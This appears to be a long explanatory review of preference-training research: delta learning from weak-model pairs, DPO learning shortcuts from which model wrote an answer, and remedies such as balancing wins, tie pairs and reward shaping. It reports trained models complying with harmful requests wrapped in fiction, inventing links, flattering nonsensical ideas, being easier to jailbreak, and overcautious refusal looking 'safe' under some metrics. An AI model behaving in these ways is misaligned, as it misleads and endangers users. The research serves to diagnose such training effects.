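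Movva and colleagues compared the two methods by taking the top ten features from each in five datasets. Forty-three of their own 50 features significantly predicted votes, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be more general and missed the arena voters' preferences for formatting and against refusals. But 21 principles still helped predict votes when the regression included both lists, so each method finds things that the other misses.

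*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) looked for a short list of common preferences in 18,319 arena votes. GPT-4o suggested reasons for each vote, which produced 4,469 different labels. Merging similar labels and dropping rare categories left 21 categories that covered more than 89% of the labels. The most common were clarity, thoroughness and accuracy. When 50 people saw some of the response pairs and a list of possible reasons, they chose "other reasons" only 8.35% of the time.

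This doesn't show that the 21 categories cover what people value. GPT-4o was instructed to give the most likely "stylistic" reasons, so clarity unsurprisingly came up often and religion wasn't among the most common categories. The 50 people were also explaining other people's votes, and GPT-4o's suggestion was among their options. The categories are still useful for comparing models. For instance, GPT-4 ranked first overall, but GPT-3.5 ranked first on votes that GPT-4o attributed to conciseness.

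All three methods infer people's reasons without asking them. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a system that tells the voter in plain language, after each choice, what it has inferred. In one version the voter confirms or removes each inference, and in another the voter can move it to a different category. After the last choice, the system uses these corrections to help estimate the voter's preferences. A mourner who picked a secular reply only because the religious one was too long could remove the inference about religion.

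## Training a model on the gap between two others

A preference pair can be useful even when both answers are worse than what the chatbot in training can already write. T-REX, for example, learned from ranked recordings of Atari games and usually beat the best recording. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model can similarly improve by learning the direction from a worse answer to a better one, even when both come from weaker models. "Delta" is their word for the gap in quality between the two answers.

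If the hypothesis is right, imitating the better answer should harm the model or at best leave it unchanged, because the model can already do as well. Training on the pair should improve the model beyond the level of the better answer. Geng and colleagues tested these predictions by comparing SFT on the chosen answers with DPO on the full pairs.

### Learning from weaker models

They began with UltraFeedback, whose answers come from many models. They removed every answer by a model with an arena score near or above that of Llama 3.2 3B (3B means 3 billion parameters) and trained two Llama models on the rest. Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 63.9 on eight standard tests of knowledge, maths, coding and similar skills. SFT on the chosen answers lowered its average to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 64.5. Llama 3.2 3B started at 57.8 and averaged 54.0 after SFT or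 59.0 after DPO.

Next, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B answer 50,000 prompts and used DPO to train it to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3.2 3B. Because the preferred answers were its own, none of them went beyond its current ability, but its average still rose to 64.3, with gains on seven of the eight tests. SFT on the same answers lowered the average to 62.7. Reversing the labels, so that the smaller model's answers counted as better, gave 63.2. The direction of the gap therefore seems to matter, although a gain of 0.4 points is small.

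The gains were much larger in the main experiment, which started from a version of Tülu 3 8B that had only been through SFT. The usual recipe for Tülu 3 uses answers from strong models with up to 72 billion parameters, which GPT-4o scores at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from a smaller model in the same family, without judging any of the answers. The table gives averages over 11 tests.

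| Pairs used for DPO | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Score of Tülu after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | various | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the original recipe on average, but Qwen 2.5 3B was better than Tülu at some things. On a set of hard maths problems it scored 63.1 to Tülu's 31.2, so Tülu's rise to 42.6 on that test isn't a case of learning from a weaker model. The instruction-following results are better evidence of that, because Qwen scored only 64.0 and Tülu still rose from 71.3 to 78.6.

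Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets from every possible pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Tülu improved more as the gap between the two models' average scores grew to about 0.55 points, but widening it further made no difference. Once the chosen answers were about as good as Tülu's own, improving them further added little. Two datasets made Tülu worse, and both paired the 72B model with another large one (32B or 14B). The researchers suspect that DPO taught Tülu to avoid rejected answers that were much better than its own.

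### Three headings over two

Geng and colleagues also tested the idea on something trivial, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer, and they trained it on answers with only two or three.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with three | 4.4 |
| DPO, three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two preferred to three | 1.1 |
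| DPO, three preferred to three | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings made it write fewer headings than before, as one would expect. Training it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two made it write 81, and nearly every word became a heading, although no training answer had more than three.

The clearest result in the study is that DPO extended a difference in formatting in the same way as a difference in quality, and much further. This should make us cautious about the other results, because the training method does not separate differences worth extending from those that aren't. If the larger model in a pair writes more accurate answers and also uses more headings, the student may learn to do both.

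The result is also relevant to votes from people. Someone who prefers three headings to two doesn't necessarily want 81. Similarly, a mourner might prefer a reply that mentions faith once to one that never does, but dislike one that mentions it in every sentence. These votes show that a person prefers more of a feature, but not how much more. To find that out, a developer needs other comparisons, including some in which the answer with more of the feature goes too far.

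### Why two flawed teachers can point the right way

To explain why the method can work, Geng and colleagues proved a result about logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Each item is a list of d random numbers, and the model has to answer yes or no. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and answers yes if the total is positive. One set of weights, θ*, gets every answer right.

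We can picture any set of weights as an arrow. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and θ*. A student that is right 80% of the time is 36 degrees from θ*, a teacher that is right 70% of the time is 54 degrees away, and one that is right 60% of the time is 72 degrees away.

Training makes the student more likely to give the better teacher's answer and less likely to give the worse teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two changes cancel. When they disagree, the student's arrow moves. Averaged over many items, it moves in the direction

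θ(better teacher) − θ(worse teacher)

with both arrows scaled to length 1. The part of this movement that points towards θ* is the difference between the cosines of the teachers' angles, here 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28. It is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate than the second, even if both are wrong more often than right.

The rest of the movement points sideways and comes from the teachers' mistakes. It does harm if it reinforces mistakes the student already makes. Write α for the cosine of each model's angle to θ*. The student improves at first if

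(α_better − α_worse) × (1 − α_student²) > α_student × overlap

where the overlap measures how far the sideways movement lines up with the student's own errors. In the example the left side is about 0.10. If the teachers' mistakes point in random directions, the overlap shrinks as the number of dimensions d grows, because two random arrows in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles. With 20 dimensions the right side would typically be about 0.14 in size, enough to spoil the training if it had the wrong sign. With 2,000 it would be about 0.013. Geng and colleagues prove that above 2,000 dimensions at least 90% of such pairs of teachers will improve the student.

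Training also has to stop in time. If it went on forever, the student's arrow would end up pointing along the difference between the teachers. When the teachers' mistakes are unrelated, that direction is only about 57% accurate in this example, which is less accurate than either teacher.

The proof depends on several assumptions that may not hold for chatbots. It assumes a linear model, inputs that follow a bell curve in every direction, and a training rule simpler than DPO. It also assumes that the teachers' mistakes are random relative to the student's. This is the most doubtful assumption, because language models often learn from similar data and may share the same faults. Faults that both teachers share equally do little harm because they cancel in the subtraction, but the student will pick up any habit that only the better teacher has, whether or not it is useful.

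### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI used the idea for its Olmo 3 models. (Geng worked on both projects, so this isn't an independent test.) *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built preference data for a version that reasons step by step before answering. Few open models of this kind existed, and the team couldn't easily collect answers from a varied pool, so for 200,000 prompts it took every chosen answer from Qwen3 32B and every rejected answer from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B.

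An early 7B version of Olmo averaged 70.3 on ten tests. Further SFT on the chosen answers lowered this to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The gains were mostly in maths, coding and logic, and the score for following instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2. The result shows that training on pairs can improve a model even when training on the chosen answers alone makes it worse. It doesn't show that a model can surpass both of the models that wrote the pairs, because Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers, scored 83.2.

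The benefit lasted through the next stage of training, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers and on general chat. Olmo averaged 71.9 when it went straight from SFT to this stage and 74.1 when it went through DPO first, though each figure comes from a single run.

For the version of Olmo that answers without reasoning first, the team compared several sources of preference data.

| Preference data | Average score |
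|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Pairs made for the previous model, Olmo 2 | 55.5 |
| Answers from newer models, judged by GPT-4.1 | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models included and the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Both of the last two combined | 60.4 |

Using newer models and a newer judge did not improve results by itself. Ettinger and colleagues think the answers had all become too good, which left little contrast between the chosen and rejected ones. Deliberately making the rejected answers worse raised the score by two points. The combined data did best, although about two thirds of its advantage over the Qwen pairs alone came from one reasoning test.

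Larger models also tend to write more. In a fifth of the Qwen pairs, the chosen answer was longer by at least 564 tokens. To keep Olmo from becoming long-winded, the team limited the length difference to 100 tokens in conversational pairs. This lowered its maths scores at first, but the more concise version did better after reinforcement learning.

### Replications and limits

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment with maths problems and an 8B reasoning model. Pairs that ranked answers from one weak model, s1-7B, above those from another, s1-3B, improved the 8B model about as much as pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1 with checked answers. SFT on the s1-7B answers made the 8B model worse. When they replaced s1-7B with stronger and stronger models, maths scores hardly changed, but science and coding scores kept rising.

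Lee and colleagues also tested what the student was learning from the pairs. They had one model write all the answers, then sorted them by whether the final result was correct. Training the student to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones raised its maths average from about 71.1 to 73.0, but every other combination helped too, including preferring incorrect answers to correct ones. They conclude that most of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. But DPO on maths answers may also help a little whichever answer is marked as better, in which case not all of the gain comes from the gap.

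Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, trained Qwen3 8B separately on three weak pairs, and each pair improved its reasoning scores. Merging the three sets of learned changes worked better, raising the average from 72.5 to 79.3. Training on all three datasets at once gave an average of only 74.9, lower than the best single pair's.

Their study also shows that the results depend heavily on the choice of pair. They trained Qwen3 8B to search for information, then had another model label its behaviour on 500 questions. Before training, Qwen3 8B checked what it found 57% of the time and adapted its searches 24% of the time. After training on one pair of search models, it checked its findings only 5% of the time but adapted its searches 89% of the time. After training on a different pair, it checked its findings 76% of the time and adapted its searches 15%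 of the time. Both pairs used the same questions and treated the larger model as the better one, and both raised the average score. Pairs from two other families of search models did not help, and one of them made Qwen3 8B worse.

The size rule was often wrong about individual pairs. Only about a fifth of the pairs had one answer that was more correct than the other when strictly compared with the known solution. In those pairs, the larger model gave the better answer 85% to 89% of the time in search tasks, but only about two thirds of the time in reasoning tasks.

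The strongest challenge comes from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took a dataset of answers written by many models and ranked by an AI judge, and replaced all the answers with pairs from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B. Across six student models, the original data raised scores by an average of 2.2 points, while the new pairs lowered them by 0.4. Several other pairs of models also did clearly worse than the original data.

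Curci and colleagues blame the habits that separate two fixed models. Suppose the larger model uses bold text in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. A student could then guess which answer is the chosen one from bold text alone, with an accuracy of

1/2 + 1/2 × |0.8 − 0.3| = 75%

Drawing pairs from many models reduces this figure, if the model that uses more bold writes the chosen answer in some pairs and the rejected answer in others. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce it. The same problem arose earlier with votes, when one agent always wrote the reply that was both more religious and shorter.

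The researchers found such clues in answers to school maths problems. A simple classifier that used only formatting, such as bold text and answer markers, could separate chosen from rejected answers perfectly for one pair of models and fairly well for another. They didn't remove the clues and retrain, so they haven't shown that formatting caused the poor results. As an indirect test, they drew answers from nine models and ranked the models by benchmark scores instead of using a judge. This gave better results than the average single pair for three of four students, but the gains were at most 1.2 points and well short of those from the judged data.

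These results are hard to reconcile with Tülu 3, where a single pair matched judged data from many models. One possible reason is that most of the students in the newer study were finished chatbots, which may have had less to gain. The finished Llama models in the earlier study also gained little. But a small Olmo 2 model that had been through only SFT didn't benefit from single pairs either, so this can't be the whole explanation.

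### An order fixed in advance

In most of these experiments, the researchers labelled the larger model's answer as better before anyone had read it. Geng and colleagues checked this rule against GPT-4o's judgments, not people's, and GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels for their best dataset. The larger and smaller models differed mainly in competence. The larger one was right on some maths and coding problems that the smaller one got wrong, and it sometimes gave more detail or showed its reasoning. Nearly everyone wants correct answers, so a developer can often guess which answer is better without asking anyone.

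A model's size doesn't indicate whether a grieving user wants religious comfort. If the larger model happens to mention faith less often, its responses will still be labeled as better, and the student may learn to mention faith less, even though no grieving user has objected. A researcher who studied the labels afterwards would learn only which model was larger, because the developer had already assumed that the larger model's responses were better. The method is good evidence that contrast helps in training, but it can't show what people value.

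The assumption that the larger model gives better answers can also be wrong. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to trick into giving harmful answers than Qwen 2.5 1.5B. After Tülu learned to prefer the larger model's answers, its average score for resisting such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suggest that this happened because the larger model is the worse of the two on this trait. That is probably only part of the reason, because the score also fell, to 82.0, with the Llama pair, in which the larger model is more resistant.

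A developer could instead use people's votes to decide which of the two models ranks higher. The results with weak models would then be encouraging, because an agent trained to offer religious comfort might well be less capable than the developer's best chatbot. Mourners could compare the agent's replies with secular ones of similar quality, and their votes might still improve the best chatbot, even if it already wrote better than both. None of the experiments described here tested this, since their labels came from model size, automatic checks or AI judges.

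## When training rewards the source of an answer

Asking people to vote, instead of always marking the larger model's answer as better, only partly solves the problem Curci and colleagues found with fixed pairs of models. If voters usually prefer one model, a learner can predict most of their votes by recognising which model wrote each answer. It may then learn that model's usual phrasing as well as, or instead of, whatever the voters liked.

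### How the shortcut lowers the loss

Reward models and DPO both train by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly the learner predicts the votes. For one pair, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the learner gives to the answer that won. A learner that knows nothing gives each answer 50%, for a loss of 0.693. If it learns only to tell two models apart, its average loss can fall as low as this:

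| Share of pairs that one model wins | Lowest average loss from source alone |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.611 |
| 90% | 0.325 |
| 100% | close to 0 |

Recognising which model wrote an answer doesn't help predict the votes if both models win equally often. If one model always wins, recognising it is enough to predict every vote. DPO's updates shrink as the votes become predictable, so the learner is then trained little on anything else.

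*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways DPO comes to rely on a feature that people don't care about, no matter how many votes of the same kind it learns from. The feature may appear more often in winning answers, or it may tend to accompany something people do want and so get some of the credit.

Suppose mourners prefer religious replies, and the model that writes most of them often opens with "Certainly!". A chatbot trained on the mourners' votes may learn to say "Certainly!" to people who are grieving. DPO can also exaggerate such a habit. In one case, training on a preference for three headings over two led to 81 headings.

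### Recognising a model by its prose

The shortcut only works if answers from different models are easy to tell apart. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It correctly identified the source of 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for random guessing. Accuracy was about 50% using only the first token of each answer.

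Obvious differences in style explain only part of this. With four smaller open models, accuracy was 96.3% on ordinary answers, 93.0% when the researchers asked for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when they asked for plain text without formatting. For the five chatbots, shuffling the words of each answer lowered accuracy only to 88.9%, so word choice helps a great deal in identifying the source.

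Rewriting the answers doesn't remove the signal either. Classifiers trained on GPT-4o mini's paraphrases of the five chatbots' answers were still right 91.4% of the time, and those trained on its Chinese translations were right 91.8% of the time. One-paragraph summaries reduced accuracy to 58.1%. A paraphrase keeps an answer's points and usually their order, so the content probably helps to identify the model too. If only one model ever mentions faith, any rewrite that keeps the meaning will still reveal the source.

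Related models are harder to distinguish. The classifier identified which of four sizes of Qwen 2.5 had written a response 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) could still detect differences between light adaptations of the same base model. But when Sun, Yin and colleagues used one model and changed only how it sampled words, a classifier choosing between two sampling methods was right 50% to 60% of the time, barely better than chance. Ordinary pairs, in which both responses come from the same model, therefore contain almost no information about source.

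The habits also pass from one model to another. Sun, Yin and colleagues used SFT to train one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time.

The source of an answer can also predict people's votes. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He et al., 2026) examines reward models for AI-generated video. On one benchmark of human choices, knowing which two systems made the videos was enough to predict 74.1% of the votes without watching the videos. The votes may still be right, since one system may be better. But a reward model can score well on such a benchmark while missing faults that people find obvious. When Li and colleagues cut a video into six segments and put them in the wrong order, people always preferred the original. The best reward model preferred it only 60.8% of the time.

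### Safety training on mixed answers

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues tested whether mixing sources affects safety. They started with six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families that had already gone through SFT on general and safety data. The researchers then built seven sets of preference pairs from the same 10,000 prompts and trained each model on each set with DPO. They did this once with general prompts and once with safety prompts.

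The results hardly support the abstract's claim that answers from several models improve general performance. For any one model, average scores on five standard tests varied by at most 0.02 between the seven sets, on a scale from 0 to 1. No set beat the model's own answers by more than 0.01. Scores on individual tests varied more. For example, one Mistral model did better on truthfulness and worse on general knowledge when its training pairs ranked GPT-4o's answers above its own.

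Safety scores varied far more. The researchers sent each trained model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share that received the worst rating.

| Pairs used for DPO | What decided the label | Average of six models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer people had chosen in the dataset, over the model's own | fixed rule | 57% | 31–69% |
| GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | fixed rule | 54% | 30–66% |
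| Larger model's answer over the model's own | fixed rule | 55% | 33–69% |
| Best and worst from six similar models | reward model | 28% | 3–45% |
| Best and worst from all eleven models | reward model | 22% | 4–39% |
| Original pairs from the dataset | people | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best and worst of the model's own answers | reward model | 14% | 1–29% |

The first three rows are a poor test of mixing sources because the source determines the label. The model's own answer is always the rejected one, even when it is a good refusal. DPO then makes the model less likely to refuse in its own words, which could explain much of the damage even if the model never learned to recognise GPT-4o's prose.

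The pools are a fairer test because any model's answer can win or lose. Training on a model's own answers still gave better results than the eleven-model pool for all six models, but for three of them the difference was only 2 or 3 points. With 100 requests, a rate of about 25% has a margin of error of roughly 8 points. Expanding the pool from six models to eleven, by adding GPT-4o and four larger open models, lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 28% to 22%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's title.

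The ranking also depends on how the researchers measured safety. On their second score, which is based on keywords, the eleven-model pool did as well as the model's own answers for one of the six models and better for the other five. Keywords are a cruder test, because a model can refuse in words that aren't on the list. GPT-4o's average ratings, like the table, favour the model's own answers. Neither measure penalises a model for refusing harmless requests, so an overcautious model would look very safe.

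Even the fairer comparison changes several things at once. Answers from other models are both recognisable and off-policy, and the best and worst answers from eleven models probably differ more in quality than the best and worst from one. The results are good evidence against always ranking a stronger model's answers above the chatbot's own, but only weak evidence that mixing sources is itself harmful.

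### Loss curves and separability

Wang, Chen and colleagues argue that the models had found a shortcut. When GPT-4o's answers always won, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, as we would expect from the earlier table when one source wins every time. When both answers came from the model itself, the loss fell slowly and stayed fairly high. The model trained with GPT-4o's answers had learned to predict its labels almost perfectly without becoming safe.

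The researchers also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. A linear classifier adds up weighted features of a text, so it can succeed only if a fairly simple difference separates the two groups. When the chosen answers came from GPT-4o and the rejected ones from the model itself, the classifier scored nearly all chosen answers close to 1 and nearly all rejected ones close to 0. When both answers in each pair came from a single model, the scores overlapped.

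Easy separation can also reflect a substantive difference, though. If every chosen answer refused a harmful request and every rejected one complied, a simple classifier could separate them by the feature a developer wants the model to learn. To show that the classifier relied on style, the researchers would have to test it on safe answers written in the style of the rejected ones and unsafe answers written in the style of the chosen ones.

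They compared the classifier's loss with the safety of the trained models and found that the models were safest when separability was moderate. They suggest that chosen and rejected answers should differ enough to teach something, but not so much that style reveals which was chosen. This is plausible, but separability changed along with the source of the answers and the labelling method, so we can't tell from this pattern which of the three mattered.

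Attempts to find the shortcut failed. One model trained on the human-chosen answers gave harmful answers 51% of the time. The rate was 49% after matching the average length of chosen and rejected answers, 60% after removing stray formatting, and 53% after keeping only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt. Nobody has shown which feature these models were using. It could still be a shortcut based on source, because word choice can identify a model even when length and format are controlled.

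### The same pairs with different labels

A cleaner test keeps the answers and changes only the labels. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) paired one answer from Gemma 2 9B with one from Mistral 7B for each of 60,000 prompts. In one dataset, a reward model chose the better answer, which was Gemma's in about 70% of the pairs. In the other, Gemma's answer was always labeled as better. The researchers trained two Llama chatbots on each dataset and had GPT-4o mini judge the chatbots on three chat benchmarks.

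| Measure | Llama 2 7B: before, reward-model labels, Gemma always wins | Llama 3.2 1B: before, reward-model labels, Gemma always wins |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length | 12.6, 14.1, 13.3 | 14.2, 20.0, 10.3 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 10.4, 11.5, 9.0 | 15.3, 21.6, 8.2 |
| MT-Bench score out of 10 | 5.41, 5.52, 5.24 | 4.66, 5.01, 4.54 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 8.9, 10.6, 6.7 | 10.9, 13.6, 14.9 |

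Always preferring Gemma's answer gave worse results on seven of the eight comparisons, and often left the chatbot worse than before training. This is the best evidence here that it helps to have each source win some pairs and lose others. But it doesn't completely isolate the shortcut's effect, because always preferring Gemma also mislabels about 30% of the pairs, if we trust the reward model.

Another measurement gives more direct evidence of a shortcut. GPT-4o mini identified the main differences between chosen and rejected answers, and then between each chatbot's answers before and after training. In the training pairs, the share of differences that were real improvements was similar in both datasets, at 40% with the reward model's labels and 36% with the fixed rule. Among the changes in Llama 2's answers after training, the shares were 29% with the reward model's labels and 19% with the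 fixed rule. For Llama 3.2, they were 34% and 23%. The chatbots trained to prefer Gemma also showed habits that separated Gemma from Mistral, such as using more emojis.

Llama 2 did best when trained on pairs of its own answers. Llama 3.2 did about as well with pairs written entirely by Gemma as with its own. But these single-model pairs had an advantage, because the reward model picked the best and worst of five answers, whereas the mixed dataset had only one answer from each model.

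### Unintended lessons in Olmo's data

Real preference datasets are messier than these experiments. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), from the AI research company Goodfire, analyses Dolci, the preference data used to train Olmo 3. Dolci has about 260,000 pairs of answers from many models. In some of these pairs, the preferred answer is always the one from the larger of two Qwen models.

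The researchers wanted to predict what a model would learn from the pairs before training it. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on the answers and used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into features, much as Movva and colleagues had done with embeddings. Features that tended to occur together formed clusters, such as religious discussion or the standard phrases of a refusal. If a cluster was more active in chosen answers than in rejected ones, the researchers predicted that DPO would increase it.

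They then trained Llama on Dolci and compared its answers from before and after. Across the clusters, the predictions matched the actual changes with an R-squared of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. Predictions about how the model would respond to particular kinds of prompts were less accurate, at 0.58, partly because many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The comparison used prompts from Dolci, so the fit may be worse on other prompts.

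Some lessons were clearly unintended. After DPO, four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters complied with more harmful requests. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account of the work, many of the training pairs that caused this put a harmful request inside a fictional story, and the chosen answer went along with it while the rejected answer refused. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so part of the change was welcome.

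Llama also learned to offer more links when people asked for help with sensitive topics, and nearly all the links the researchers checked were invented. It began to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics, although its scores on standard tests of flattery hardly changed. Ai2 (2026), which makes Olmo, points out that outsiders could trace such changes to individual pairs because it publishes all its training data.

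A second study, *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* by Sun, Conmy and Engels, found that Olmo's safety-related values became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. To predict the changes during DPO, they took the difference in the model's internal activity between chosen and rejected answers and measured how far it pointed in the direction of each value. The predicted and actual orders of the changes had a rank correlation of 0.741, where 1 would mean the same order.

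The researchers concluded that most of the change came from Olmo refusing less often. Their method sounds like a way to read many values from a dataset, but it had probably detected little besides this drop in refusals. A developer who saw dozens of values change could easily think the votes had taught the model a whole outlook.

Neither study shows that using several models caused these changes. A pair in which the chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses teaches compliance regardless of which model wrote each answer, and a single model can write both. Always choosing the larger model's answer could have created such pairs if that model complied more often, but neither study tested this. Researchers could test whether mixing models matters by training Olmo on pairs written by a single model, with the same prompts and the same proportions of refusals among the chosen and rejected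 answers. If Olmo still became less safe, the mixture of models would not be the cause.

### Letting each model win and lose

Developers can check for the shortcut before training by counting how often each model wins. If one model wins 700 of 1,000 pairs against another, they could keep all 300 of its losses and a random 300 of its wins. The source alone would then not predict which answer won, but the developers would have discarded 400 votes.

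Wins may be balanced overall but not for each kind of prompt. One model might win most maths questions and the other most questions about grief, so a learner could still do well by recognising the topic and the source together. A developer would have to balance the wins within each topic.

Balancing can also hide what people value. Suppose one agent always offers religious comfort, the other never does, and mourners choose the religious reply 70% of the time. Balancing would remove the shortcut, but the record would then show no preference between the two kinds of reply. It would be better to have both agents write both kinds, so that votes could favour religious comfort while each agent won half the time.

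A reward model can pick answers from either source as the better one without any human votes, but it may be biased towards some sources. *RewardBench 2* compared reward models on answers from eight chatbots and found that they slightly favoured answers from their own base model. In a mixed pool, this bias could partly restore the link between source and label.

### Making the two answers more alike

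Huang and Goyal also tried to choose pairs with fewer irrelevant differences. They score each pair by

(σ(r) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

where r is the gap in quality according to a reward model, and σ turns it into a probability as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The number of word-level edits between the answers is e, and p is the difference in their log-probabilities under the chatbot in training. A high score means a large gain in quality for a small change in text.

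For each prompt, the researchers picked the highest-scoring pair from five Gemma answers and five Mistral answers, still requiring one answer from each model. Llama 3.2's length-corrected win rate rose from 20.0 to 24.5, about the same as with Gemma's answers alone. Some of this gain must come from having five answers to choose from instead of one. Similarity between answers isn't enough either, since Llama 2's win rate fell from 22.4 to 14.8 when the researchers ignored quality and chose the most similar of its own answers.

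Moya and colleagues instead add ties, in which the two answers have the same content and different styles, and each is equally likely to count as the winner. A chatbot that prefers one style will often be wrong about these pairs, so training weakens the preference. If m is the gap between the scores it gives the two answers, the strength of the correction is proportional to

tanh(m/2)

which is zero when the chatbot is indifferent and levels off when its preference is strong. The researchers therefore suggest using the ties with the largest gaps.

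In one experiment, the safer answer in each training pair always won and usually had more emojis. The researchers then tested the model on pairs where the safer answer usually had fewer. After training with 500 well-chosen ties, the model picked the safer answer 68.4% of the time, compared with 59.3% for 500 random ties. In a similar test with hotel recommendations, the figures were 92.1% and 74.6%. Emojis are easy to remove, but to make ties that differ only in source, a developer would have to rewrite one model's answer in another's style without changing what it offers the reader. Paraphrasing evidently keeps much of what identifies the original model.

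Li and colleagues avoid the problem by making each pair from one video and changing a single property, such as the order of events. They took an existing reward model that had learned from human votes and trained it further on 160,000 of these pairs, which raised its score on a separate benchmark from 56.3% to 63.5%. The change itself determines the label, which works for shuffled scenes because everyone prefers the right order. A developer could also make pairs that differ only in religious comfort, but would still need people to vote on them.

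### Filtering and correcting the reward

Developers can also remove or relabel pairs that teach the wrong lesson, as Movva and colleagues did when they reversed arena votes that had gone against refusals. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead edits answers during training without changing their meaning, and gives less weight to pairs where the edit shifts the reward model's preference.

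Goodfire compared several such remedies on Dolci. One of them, reward shaping, keeps every pair and corrects the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ × (score for the unwanted feature)

The number λ sets the strength of the correction, and a developer can reverse the sign to encourage a feature. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing needless refusals. It also kept much of the general improvement from DPO.

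The corrections were often imprecise. When the researchers tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds usually fell too. Four unwanted habits appeared only with particular prompts, and the researchers could reliably reduce just one of them, inventing links. Even then, the model invented links more often than it had before DPO. Filtering out examples of one strange kind of fan fiction didn't stop the model from learning to write it, possibly because related examples elsewhere in the data taught the same thing.

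Nobody has used these methods to remove the source of an answer as a feature. Doing so would be risky if the source and the value were correlated, because penalising one agent's prose could also penalise the religious comfort that only that agent offers.

### Using the model's own answers

If both answers come from the chatbot in training, there is no second source to recognise. This worked best for safety in *More is Less* and for Llama 2 in Huang and Goyal's experiments. But training a chatbot on its own answers also has an advantage unrelated to recognising a source. *CroCo* (2026) trained the language model EuroLLM 9B on pairs written entirely by a different model, aya 3B. Neither answer could win because of its source, yet EuroLLM's scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly. Training on its own answers improved it in 10 of 14 settings. Some of the harm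 that researchers attribute to mixed sources may therefore come from training on unfamiliar answers of any kind.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes a compromise that is cheaper than labelling new answers throughout training. A developer generates one batch of the model's own answers before training and mixes it with an existing dataset. This adds pairs without a source cue, but the cue remains in the existing pairs.

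Asking one chatbot for answers that reflect diverse values adds contrast between the answers without a second model, but openings like Llama's "As someone who values productivity" can become a shortcut too. If these openings appear mostly in the answers that voters choose, a model trained on the votes can learn to favor the openings themselves, just as it can learn to favor another chatbot's writing style.
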